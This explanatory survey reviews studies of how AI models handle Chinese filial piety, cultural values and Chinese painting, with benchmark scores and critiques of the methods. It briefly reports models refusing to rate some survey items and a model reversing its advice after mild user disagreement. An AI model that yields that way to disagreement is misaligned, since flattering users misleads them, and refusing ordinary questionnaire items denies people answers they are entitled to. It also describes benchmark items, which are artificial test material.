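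For an informal test in *The Missing Sentence*, the blogger pakesmichael asked models in July 2026, in Chinese, what a 28-year-old woman in Shenzhen should do when her ageing parents want her to come home to a stable job. Each model answered five times, and pakesmichael counted the answers that made her own wishes the deciding factor.

| Model | Answers that left the decision to her |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 5 |
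| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, extended thinking | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning mode | 5 of 5 |

Kimi K3 treated the question as a negotiation in which the parents had a say. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because if the 18 positive answers had fallen at random among the 25, Kimi K3 would have had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting none. But this is one question about one family, and the results do not divide American models from Chinese ones, since DeepSeek is also Chinese. The practical advice hardly differed. Every answer suggested agreeing on a period of two or three years with clear targets, visiting and calling more often, and arranging health insurance for the parents.

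Some answers did redefine filial piety. Gemini with extended thinking described its essence as "growing into an adult who can bear responsibility". DeepSeek wrote in four of its five answers that true filial piety means living your own life well and being strong enough to support your parents. This is close to the personal-choice misreading, though DeepSeek's version keeps the duty of support. The blogger, pakesmichael, suspects that DeepSeek learned the line from Chinese online advice, which is plausible. If so, the model was repeating a modern Chinese revision of *xiao* and wrongly presented it as the true meaning. The blogger doesn't read Chinese, and Claude helped design the test, score the answers and write the post, so a Chinese speaker should repeat the test.

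Models may also change their position when users disagree. *LLMs Create Fragmented and Contradictory Moral Orders in Eldercare*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference, tested GPT-4o-mini on eldercare dilemmas set in China. The study varied the user's sex, age, education, siblings and rural or urban origin, and had the user object to the model's advice. The model reversed its position after mild disagreement from some users but held firm with others. These findings are preliminary, and the abstract gives no figures.

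### A test that would settle more

A better test would ask separately what *xiao* requires and what the user should do. It could use the engineer's case and vary her father's health and his instructions:

| Father's situation | If *xiao* were obedience | What the classical texts support |
|---|---|---|
| Needs daily help, asks her to return | She must return | A strong duty to see that he is well cared for |
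| Needs daily help, tells her to stay | She need not return | The same duty, despite what he says |
| Healthy, orders her to return | She must return | She may object gently; the texts differ on whether she must then give way |
| Wants her home to help hide a fraud | She must return and help | She should refuse and try to dissuade him |

Each version would also come in two forms, one in which she wants to stay in Toronto and one in which she wants to go home. Her wishes could reasonably change the model's advice, but they should not change its explanation of what the classical texts require. If the explanation did change, the model would be treating *xiao* as a matter of personal choice.

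Researchers would put the questions to several American and Chinese models, in English and in Chinese written by native speakers, and repeat each one many times. Scoring the answers would not require deciding whether the engineer ought to go home. Specialists in Confucian texts would mark the explanations without knowing which model wrote them, and a survey of Chinese families would provide the standard for a third question, about what relatives would expect.

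*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in conversations with simulated users who gradually revealed their circumstances. The users came from ten countries, including China, and the topics included managing filial obligations. In one example, a Chinese Singaporean woman who works night shifts has to arrange the rites for the seventh day after a death in her family. A model fails if it suggests skipping duties without a plan, and does well if it offers a short schedule and ways to delegate. However, the published scores combine all topics, and GPT-5 mini simulated the users, judged the answers and ranked first among the models. A test of *xiao* could build on this method, but it would need a separate score for filial obligations and human judges who know the texts on filial piety.

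## Whose values the models express

The advice a chatbot gives the engineer in Toronto depends on its knowledge and its priorities, such as how much weight it gives her father's needs against her own wishes. Researchers usually study a model's priorities with questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people. In the largest comparison, both Chinese-made and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Other studies found that models' answers are closer to Chinese values when the prompt is in Chinese, or when the developer is Chinese. Most of these results can be true together, although they seem contradictory.

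### What a model's answers can mean

One widely used moral questionnaire includes the statement "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and people rate from 1 to 5 how well it describes them. To test a model, researchers put the statement and the scale in a prompt and instruct the model to reply only with a number. Because the reply can vary, they often ask many times and average the results.

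A model's rating of 4 is evidence of how it tends to answer this question when asked in this form. The rating may come from a steady tendency, which would matter to users if it also affected the model's advice. It may also come from chance or the wording of the prompt.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate these influences. They gave 12 models ten survey questions in English, on subjects such as happiness, God and abortion. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

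ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations that could be scored (42%). In those cases, repeating and rewording the question changed a model's answer more than the models typically differed from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion at all, although such questions are among the best at distinguishing countries.

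The ten questions also place a model on a map of the world's countries, where one axis runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) had placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their 12 models, and all ten, including four from China, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. The exact positions are much less reliable. By the published coordinates, GPT-4o is about 0.5 units from Yi-6B, a Chinese-made model, but 3 units from its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units.

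So a single questionnaire is a poor way to rank models. *Randomness, Not Representation*, by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, also found such tests unreliable. But the models could still all lean the same way despite this noise. If every model gave nearly the same American answer, the spread between models would be tiny, and that alone would make the ratio high.

### Twenty models and thousands of people

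*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (December 2025) is the largest direct comparison of American and Chinese models with American and Chinese people. It covers ten models from American companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

The researchers gave the models two questionnaires. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements on six themes: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the first questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American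 people on the second. Each model answered every item 20 times in each of six conditions, which combined a prompt language (English or Chinese) with an assigned persona (Chinese, American or none).

To compare a model with a person, the researchers used cosine similarity, here applied to ratings instead of word counts. They first adjusted each set of ratings to have an average of zero, so that a habit of giving high or low numbers wouldn't affect the result. The following example uses three actions and invented ratings:

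| | Divorce | Corporal punishment | Death penalty | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 2 | 5 | |
| Person A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Person B | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Person C | 2 | 8 | 5 | −1.0 |

The model's average is 5, so its adjusted ratings are 3, −3 and 0. Person B's are 0, −3 and 3, so their cosine similarity is:

(3 × 0 + (−3) × (−3) + 0 × 3) / (√18 × √18) = 9/18 = 0.5

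Person A is more permissive than the model about everything, but their similarity is 1 because they share the same pattern of approval. In this study, "answering like an American" therefore means having similar priorities, even if the numbers differ.

### The American lean

On the World Values Survey items, the models' answers were less similar to Chinese people's than to Americans', by 0.30 overall. This gap was only slightly smaller for Chinese-made models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, and the developer's country made no detectable difference.

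The moral questionnaire comparison covered all 20 models. The main World Values Survey analysis excluded five (Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V2, ERNIE-4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) because they refused to answer some items in all 20 attempts. Most of the five answered when given a persona, and the lean remained when the researchers included them. The 20 repeats account for chance variation in the answers, but the study used only one wording in each language, so it doesn't show how much rewording would change the answers.

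The researchers then removed items to see which ones caused the lean towards Americans. On the moral questionnaire, the main cause was the statements about care, which Americans and the models rated highest but Chinese respondents rated only average. The models' answers on loyalty and authority, which are closer to Confucian concerns about family and hierarchy, did not cause the lean, since removing either theme made it slightly stronger.

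The World Values Survey questions that contributed most were about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and improperly taking government benefits. Models and Americans were more accepting than Chinese respondents of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of the other two. Chinese-made models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American-made models did.

None of this shows that the models misrepresent Chinese tradition, since approving of divorce is not a mistake about what Confucius taught. Present-day Chinese opinion also differs from the classical ideal, so it would be odd to call a model un-Confucian for disapproving of benefit fraud more than Chinese respondents do.

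The human comparison on the moral questionnaire also has a problem. The average Chinese answers resembled individual Americans' answers slightly more than individual Chinese people's. This could happen if Chinese respondents differed more from each other than Americans did, because any set of answers would then match individual Chinese respondents less well. The gap was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so this can't explain all of the models' lean toward American answers. But the World Values Survey result is stronger evidence, because there the average Chinese answers resembled individual Chinese people's answers more than individual Americans'.

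### The effect of prompts and personas

The researchers also measured how much similarity rose when some feature of the model or prompt matched the respondent's nationality:

| Feature that matched | World Values Survey | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Persona | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Developer's country | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Each effect is small, but a Chinese prompt makes the answers both more like Chinese people's and less like Americans', and both shifts narrow the gap between nationalities. By a rough calculation, replacing an English prompt and American persona with a Chinese prompt and Chinese persona would reduce the World Values Survey gap substantially, from about 0.38 to 0.22, though the answers would still be closer to Americans'.

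The persona result matters most for accuracy because a company that used persona answers instead of a survey could misjudge Chinese opinion.

### The same question in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, studied how the same model's answers change between English and Chinese. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, for every measure they collected 100 answers per language from each of two models, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5.

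Some tasks measured social orientation, or how far people put relationships and group norms ahead of personal goals. In one, the model chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues. Both models chose circles that overlapped more when prompted in Chinese, which counts as a more interdependent answer.

Other tasks measured cognitive style. An analytic thinker relies on formal logic and explains behaviour by personality, while a holistic thinker pays more attention to context. One task gave the models two premises, that all things made of plants are healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, and asked whether it followed that cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The models were more likely to accept the argument in English and to reject it in Chinese, and rejecting it counts as holistic.

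The difference also appeared in practical advice. When GPT chose an insurance slogan, it was more likely to pick the one about "your family's future" in Chinese and the one about "your future" in English. Adding the persona "You are an average person born and living in China" to an English prompt moved the answers towards those the models gave in Chinese.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. But later critics said each task had only about 4 to 12 items. Asking the same few questions 100 times shows that the difference is consistent on those questions, but gives little evidence that it holds on others. Interdependence is also a concept from modern psychology, so a high score isn't evidence that a model understands *ren* or filial piety.

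### Attempts to repeat the finding

*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* found no overall effect of prompt language in any of its four main experiments. Its logic experiment is the most convincing. It had 30 items, compared with four in the study it criticizes, and language made no significant difference for any model.

Two of the other experiments are weak tests of the original claim. One was meant to replace the scales of collectivism, but its sample item, about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time, doesn't measure collectivism. In the other, the researchers told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of persona makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the instruction could have hidden the effect under study. An exact repeat was impossible, however, because Lu and colleagues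 hadn't released their test items.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in Chinese and English, with 100 trials per condition. In one task, the models chose which two of three things go together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians are more likely to pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies, and Americans are more likely to pair the two animals. GPT-4o scored higher for pairing by relationship in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30), as Lu and colleagues would predict, but ERNIE scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78). Averaged across the two models, the scores were nearly the same in both languages. GPT-4o, the American model, gave the more "East Asian" answers in both.

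Other tasks gave equally mixed results. Chinese prompts made the models slightly more likely to explain an employee's lateness by collective causes, as expected. The study also tested two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0. East Asians tend to draw landscapes with more objects than North Americans do, but DALL-E 3 included more objects than iRAG-1.0, averaging 11.5 against 8.1. When asked for a picture of success, iRAG-1.0 produced 41 calm scenes and DALL-E 3 only two. This difference matches the human pattern.

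In a task about ideal feelings, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the maximum average score in every English trial. Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to training that makes chatbots behave like cheerful assistants. If they are right, some questionnaire answers reflect this training more than any national culture.

### Are Chinese-made models more collectivist?

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), Liu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that Chinese-made models lean towards collectivism and American ones towards individualism. They gave 472 moral-choice scenarios in Chinese to two American models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini Pro, and two Chinese ones, ERNIE and the small ChatGLM2-6B. They also gave the same scenarios to 30 Chinese university students. ChatGPT had written the first drafts of the scenarios, which may have favoured it.

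The evidence for collectivism is weak. When Liu and colleagues ranked the principles behind each model's choices, public safety and social order ranked high for ERNIE, while respect for individual wishes ranked high for ChatGPT and Gemini. But independence also ranked high for ERNIE. They also treated a lack of firmness as a sign of collectivism, although a model's answers can lack firmness for many reasons. ERNIE rated its certainty as 2 out of 3 in 97% of cases.

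The American models' choices agreed with the students' more closely than the Chinese-made models' did. ChatGLM's ranking of principles was the closest to the students', but the ranking left out choices that a model was "not very certain" about, and these made up 43% of ChatGLM's answers. A sample of 30 students is also too small to represent Chinese opinion.

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, a four-page workshop paper by Kan, He and colleagues (2026), reports a clearer division. In its audit, Western models consistently prioritized ideas such as "autonomy", and Chinese models ideas such as "harmony". The paper describes the contrast as stark, but its abstract gives no figures. Jeripity Venkata cites another 2024 study, of eight models, in which those trained in the United States were less collectivist than those trained in China.

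### Do the findings conflict?

Most of these findings are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose a scale runs from 0, the average American answer, to 10, the average Chinese answer. The following positions are invented:

| Model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| American | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese-made | 2 | 4 |

Both models move towards the Chinese average when the prompt is in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues found. In each language, the Chinese-made model is closer to that average than the American one, as Kan and colleagues would expect. But all four positions are below 5, so every answer is still closer to the American average. Lu and colleagues measured the difference between prompt languages (the columns), Kan and colleagues measured the difference between models (the rows), and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* measured the distance from each end of the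 scale. It also found small differences between languages and between models.

The stark difference one study found between American and Chinese-made models is hard to reconcile with the interaction of 0.03 in another, unless harmony and autonomy are unusual among values or the two studies' models differed greatly. The effect of prompt language is also less general than Lu and colleagues' results suggested, because it weakened, disappeared or reversed with other models and tasks. The shared American lean has better support, at least for 2025 models on these two questionnaires.

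### A test of "Chinese values"

A different way to test values is to score models against a list of Chinese ones. *ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,895 open-ended questions in Chinese. Each question gives the model a role, such as a doctor or diplomat, and presses it to support something that conflicts with one of 16 core values. A second model then scores the answer from 0 to 100, where 0 means the answer took the wrong position.

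The choice of values largely determines what the test measures. Yang and colleagues took their 16 values from "published official frameworks" and sociological literature, and ten graduate students in political theory wrote the questions. Eight of the values share their Chinese names with items on the government's list of twelve core socialist values: freedom, democracy, equality, integrity, rule of law, civility, dedication and harmony. Social order, the category that includes human rights, democracy and the rule of law, accounts for 62% of the questions. Benevolence (仁愛, which contains the character for *ren*) has 105 questions, or less than 4%, and filial piety isn't one of the 16 values.

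Only about a fifth of ABench's questions contain terms that Yang and colleagues consider specifically Chinese. Most of these terms are political or legal, such as "National Security Law", "Chinese Dream" and "Four Confidences", though the list also includes "traditional virtues". They reasonably describe ABench as a test of "socio-legal compliance" as well as cultural values, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a test of traditional Chinese ethics.

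The scores don't support the idea that American models are worse at expressing these values:

| Model | Developer's country | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | about 86 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | China | 56 |
| MiniMax-M2 | China | 47 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | China | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 | United States | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 32 |
| ERNIE-X1.1 | China | 23 |

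These are eight of the 16 models. The three American ones came first, fifth and eighth overall. Doubao-Seed-1.6, one of the models tested, wrote the marking criteria and marked the answers. Two other Chinese-made models re-marked a sample of the answers from six models and ranked those models in the same order, so bias in favour of Doubao probably doesn't explain the ranking.

Claude's lead doesn't mean it is the most Chinese of the models. In one question, a police captain must defend a plan to require voters in border counties to pass a security check. A good answer opposes the plan because it violates the right to vote in China's constitution. Claude scored 100, Doubao 81 and MiniMax 57, and the other models scored 0. An American civil-liberties lawyer would probably oppose the plan too, though without citing Chinese law.

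A question on benevolence (*ren*) asks the model to write a letter for an ageing football captain who wants to force the coach to keep him in the team. Most models wrote an aggressive letter and scored 0, while Claude, Doubao and Kimi removed the threat and scored 100. The question mainly tests whether a model will resist a bad instruction, which a model could do well without being able to explain why Confucius called *ren* a return to ritual.

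## How models interpret Chinese paintings

A good test of how a model interprets Chinese paintings must show how much of its answer comes from the picture and how much from training text. It must also check whether the model interprets the painting by the conventions its painter followed, which differ from those of most European painting between the Renaissance and the nineteenth century.

### The conventions

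European painters of that period usually relied on two techniques. Single-point perspective shows a scene from one fixed position, so that parallel lines running away from the viewer meet at a point. Modelling in light and shade makes objects look solid by shifting gradually from bright to dark. Viewers accustomed to these techniques tend to judge a picture by how real it looks. Many Chinese painters, especially those who painted landscapes in ink, had other aims.

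Chinese critics look closely at brush and ink (*bimo*), meaning the strength and speed of a line and whether the ink is dark or pale, wet or dry. Painters depicted the surfaces of rocks and hillsides with established types of texture stroke (*cun*), such as long "hemp-fibre" strokes. A viewer who expects light and shadow to show volume will look for a lit side and a shaded side, and may mistake the strokes for clumsy shading.

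In Chinese paintings, bare paper can stand for mist, water or sky, and painters planned it as carefully as the painted parts. Paint normally covers the whole surface of a European oil painting, so a viewer used to oil paintings may think a Chinese scroll is unfinished.

A Chinese landscape painting can combine several viewpoints. The eleventh-century painter Guo Xi described three "distances": looking up at a peak from its foot, past the front of a mountain to what lies behind it, and across from a near mountain to far ones. He wanted landscapes that a person could walk through, gaze at, wander in and live in, according to the profile of him in Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi's *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2025). Nobody could see all three distances from one place, so a viewer who expects single-point perspective may think the painter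 got the geometry wrong.

In Chinese paintings, the meaning of a plant or animal often depends on what appears beside it. *CultiVerse* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the lotus, which suggests purity on its own and a happy couple when shown with mandarin ducks. A cat with butterflies expresses a wish for long life, because "cat and butterfly" (猫蝶, *māodié*) sounds like a word for people in their eighties (耄耋, *màodié*). European painting also has symbols, such as the lily for the Virgin Mary, but a viewer who is admiring how lifelike the cat looks has no reason to look for a pun.

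Two more terms describe the effect of the whole painting. In the sixth century, the critic Xie He put *qiyun*, or vitality, first among his six canons of painting. *Yijing* ("artistic conception") is the mood or world that a painting evokes beyond what it shows. Neither depends on accurate likeness, which the eleventh-century poet Su Shi thought a childish way to judge paintings. Someone trained in perspective and shading can decide whether a scene looks real without noticing either quality.

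### One plum branch at five levels

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCA-BENCH*, collected 7,410 artworks from eight traditions, each with an expert critique in Chinese and English. They divide the understanding of art into five levels, which they illustrate with an unnamed ink painting of plum blossom. A real example is Wang Mian's *Ink Plum*, a fourteenth-century handscroll in the Palace Museum in Beijing:

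1. Seeing: a flowering branch stretches across the paper in greys and black, with much of the paper left bare.
2. Technique: Wang Mian used ink on paper, with pale dabs for the petals and darker ink for their centres.
3. Symbolism: plum trees flower in the cold, so the blossom stands for endurance and integrity. Wang Mian's poem on the scroll says that the flowers don't need anyone to praise their colour.
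4. History: he lived under the Mongol Yuan dynasty and made his name as a painter of plum blossom. Later writers grouped the plum with the orchid, bamboo and chrysanthemum as the "Four Gentlemen", using the Confucian word *junzi*.
5. Aesthetics: the spring of the branch gives the painting its *qiyun*. The bare paper suggests cold, clear air, and the *yijing* is of a person who stays upright in hard times.

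Readers can check most claims about technique and history in a reference book, but judging claims about *qiyun* takes experience with paintings. Symbolism is the easiest level to fake, because "plum blossom means endurance" is true of almost any Chinese plum painting, and a model that has the title can produce that interpretation without using the image.

### Naming a concept and explaining it

In a pilot test of five models on 336 works, Yu and colleagues used a program to search the models' critiques for keywords for each level. The models covered 78% to 89% of the expected topics on the first two levels, but only 41% to 58% on the other three. GPT-4o's coverage fell from 87.1% to 46.8%, and that of the Chinese-made Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

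The pilot's low scores are weak evidence that models cannot interpret Chinese paintings. The experts' own critiques covered at least 93% of the topics on the first two levels and 70% to 89% on the rest, so some of the models' drop after the second level is normal. In another experiment, which used only Chinese and Western art, four models including GPT-4o mentioned over 98% of the expected topics. The researchers attribute the higher scores to better keyword lists for those two traditions. If they are right, the low scores came mainly from the other five traditions.

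A keyword count also gives a model credit for naming a concept without showing how it applies to the painting. GPT-4o wrote twice that a Song dynasty landscape had *qiyun* but never explained where. An expert pointed to the layers of mist, the varied brushwork and the blank space.

The 2025 study by Yu and colleagues has a similar problem. They compared four models with 163 commentaries by nine art historians, using another program to estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each text dealt with a topic:

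| Topic | Art historians | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushwork | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Symbolism | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Historical context | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| *Yijing* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The models discussed brushwork far more than the historians did, but the prompt required the models to cover both brushwork and *yijing*. Llama 3.1 8B accepts only text, so it could not process the paintings, yet its score for *yijing* almost matched the historians'. The program also rated the historians' logic as less clear than every model's, which is more reason to doubt the program's ratings than the historians' logic.

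The models then received background notes and personas. The highest overall score, 9.2 out of 10, went to Qwen answering as "Mama Zola", an invented West African textile artist, matching the experts' average. The best score for the persona of Su Shi, who helped to found the theory of scholar painting, was 8.5. Mama Zola is unlikely to be the better guide to Chinese painting, so answers probably score higher for covering many topics.

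All 163 commentaries are about one series, the *Twelve Months* by Giuseppe Castiglione, an Italian who painted for the Qing court. Because he combined Chinese and European methods, his work is a poor test of whether a model can interpret Chinese paintings without relying on European conventions.

### Fifteen models and 294 artworks

A judge who reads the whole critique can tell whether a model has explained a term or only mentioned it. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, January 2026), a companion study to VULCA-Bench, used this method. Fifteen models wrote about 294 artworks from six traditions, including 50 Chinese works. The prompt named the artist, title and tradition, and told the model to cover all five levels.

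The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, an American model. It compared each critique with an expert's and gave marks from 1 to 5 for coverage of the five levels, use of the tradition's own concepts, depth of interpretation, accuracy and quality of writing. These are the results for seven of the models, across all six traditions:

| Model | Developer's country | Overall | Coverage | Depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
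| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 4.27 | 4.49 | 4.38 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | China | 4.21 | 4.49 | 4.41 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 4.00 | 4.23 | 4.04 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.57 | 3.88 | 3.21 | 3.09 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | China | 3.15 | 3.57 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | China | 3.01 | 3.50 | 2.64 | 2.72 |

The four Chinese-made models came second, eleventh, fourteenth and last, so the developer's country was a poor guide to the result.

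Yu and colleagues conclude that the models interpreted art less well than they described it. The evidence is indirect because the judge did not score description separately. Across the 15 models, coverage, which includes all five levels, averaged 4.02, while depth, which concerns only the top three levels, averaged 3.59. For the two leading models, the difference between the two scores was only about a tenth of a point.

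Accuracy had the lowest average of the five scores, at 3.34. It matters more than depth when assessing misrepresentation, because a deep critique that gets the symbolism wrong will mislead readers, while a shallow one may not.

Two critiques of Chinese works show the range of scores. One, on a landscape album by Wang Jian, identified hemp-fibre strokes in the rocks, linked them to Song and Yuan landscape painting, and scored 4.80. The other, on Shen Zhou's *Farewell at Jingjiang*, scored 2.45. It called the composition "reasonable", the brushwork "exquisite" and the artistic conception "profound", which could apply to many other scrolls. Even the better critique may partly reflect text about Wang Jian in the model's training data, since the prompt named him.

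### The gap between Chinese and Western art

Western art received the highest average scores of the six traditions, and 13 of the 15 models scored higher on it than on Chinese art. The average gap between the two was 0.39 points. Yu and colleagues also express it as Cohen's d, which compares the gap with the usual spread of scores within each group:

d = (average for Chinese art − average for Western art) / pooled standard deviation

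The result was −0.74, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.53 points. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen critique of a Western work would score higher than a randomly chosen critique of a Chinese one about 70% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, scoring 1.08 points lower on Chinese art than on Western art, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.07 points higher on Chinese art. Only one other model scored at least as high on Chinese art, so at least three of the four Chinese-made models must have scored lower on it too.

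The gap was about the same (0.40) for landscapes alone, so it does not come from comparing landscapes with portraits. But the study did not control for fame. One of the Western works was Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. A critique of it scored 4.95, and the models' training data probably includes far more about it than about most scrolls. Different experts also wrote the reference critiques for the two traditions, so the Chinese references may have been harder to match.

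To check whether the judge was biased, the researchers removed the label naming the tradition from 50 of GPT-4o's critiques. The gap widened slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. They argue that this rules out bias, but it doesn't, because a judge can easily tell from a mention of hemp-fibre strokes that the painting is Chinese.

### How far to trust the judge

Claude Opus 4.5 marked 15 models, including itself, though it placed itself only fourth. A more serious problem is that the marks depend heavily on which model is the judge. The researchers tried eight judges, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-4o was the most lenient, with an average mark of 4.52, and Opus was the strictest, with 3.42.

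Opus and GPT-5 both marked a set of 150 critiques, and the intraclass correlation between their marks was −0.50. The correlation is 1 when two judges give identical marks and close to 0 when their marks are unrelated. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the judges' different scales, but a difference in strictness cannot make the correlation negative, because its sign depends on whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together. If −0.50 is correct, critiques that one judge marked highly tended to get low marks from the other. A different judge might therefore have changed the ranking of the models, and perhaps the gap between Chinese and Western art.

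Human experts did better, but their agreement was only moderate. Pairs of experts scored 299 of the critiques, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 (weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses). It was 0.54 for coverage and writing quality, but 0.35 for cultural concepts, depth and accuracy. These three marks depend most on interpretation, and they are the qualities the study was meant to measure. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since two specialists can reasonably differ about a painting's *yijing*.

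The researchers also calibrated the judge's overall marks, using 295 critiques that people had scored:

calibrated mark = 1 + 4σ(a × judge's mark + b)

As in the reward-model formula, σ gives a number between 0 and 1. The researchers chose a and b to bring the marks as close as possible to the human ones. This can correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall. On 155 other critiques, the correction reduced the average error by 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446.

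Calibration cannot correct the order of the critiques, because a higher mark from the judge always becomes a higher calibrated mark. The rank correlation with human scores was about 0.45 both before and after calibration. Calibration also can't remove a bias against Chinese art, since the same formula applies to every tradition. Human experts scored 99 critiques of Chinese art and 97 of Western art, but the paper doesn't report whether they also gave the critiques of Chinese art lower marks. That comparison would be better evidence than the judge's marks.

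### Questions with fixed answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for a judge. The best-known result comes from CII-Bench, a set of six-option questions introduced in *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o correctly answered 51.8% of the questions on traditional culture. Researchers still cite this figure, but it is out of date. Even then, the score was less bad than it sounds, because three Chinese doctoral students averaged 65.9% and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B, got 59.9%. In a sample of GPT-4o's errors from the whole benchmark, 16% came from a lack of cultural knowledge and 36% from overlooking something in the image, often written text.

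*CARTBENCH* (April 2026) has 14,421 questions about 1,589 works in the Palace Museum, including paintings, calligraphy and ceramics. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from catalogue entries, and an art expert who checked 1,000 of them found one error. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 87% of the questions about paintings correctly, and GPT-5-mini answered 84%. These scores are not a fair comparison of Chinese and American models, because the only American models tested were small, cheap ones.

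Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5-mini had much more trouble dating a work from its style than answering other kinds of questions. They got 56% and 46% of the dating questions right, respectively, compared with 78% to 94% on the other kinds. Dating requires close study of brushwork and materials, and it is harder because Chinese painters often work in the style of earlier masters.

*CARTBENCH* also tested open-ended interpretation. Three specialists read four models' interpretations of 25 famous works, rejected any with serious errors and rated the rest. They rejected 12% of Qwen3-VL-235B's, 13% of GPT-5-mini's and 29% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, often for naming the wrong dynasty or misreading the subject. The interpretations that passed averaged between 3.57 and 3.75 out of 5 on the main criteria, where 3 meant competent and 4 meant distinctive and well supported. These models often produced reasonable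 interpretations, and factual mistakes were a bigger problem than a lack of depth. The sample is small, but this result fits the low accuracy marks in Yu and colleagues' companion study.

The models appear much weaker in a third task, in which they wrote catalogue essays on 86 works. A program measured how closely each essay matched an expert's. Human writers averaged 0.70 and the best model 0.26. Like the comparisons of ChatGPT with Legge, this measures resemblance to one text. The human score is also suspiciously high, because people who write independently about a painting seldom share so much wording. The human writers may have used the same sources as the expert. Specialists who read essays by three of the models found major factual errors in only 5% to 9%.

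The hardest task was to pick the genuine work from a pair containing a close imitation. Ten models each judged ten pairs from photographs and got between four and six right. Their combined total was 49 out of 100, about what guessing would produce. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, but none showed any sign of skill. Specialists who reviewed the mistakes thought the models had relied too much on seals, inscriptions and rich detail, and too little on whether the brushwork and ink were consistent across the whole painting.

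## Generating images in the Chinese painting tradition

A text-to-image model can make a picture look Chinese with grey mountains, mist and a red seal, but following the tradition takes more. The style has to be right, with brush and ink conveying form as shading does in an oil painting. The objects have to suit the subject and period, so a Tang dynasty (618–907) poet shouldn't wear the long plait that men wore under the Qing. A picture can get all of this right and still miss the mood of its subject, which is close to what critics mean by *yijing*.

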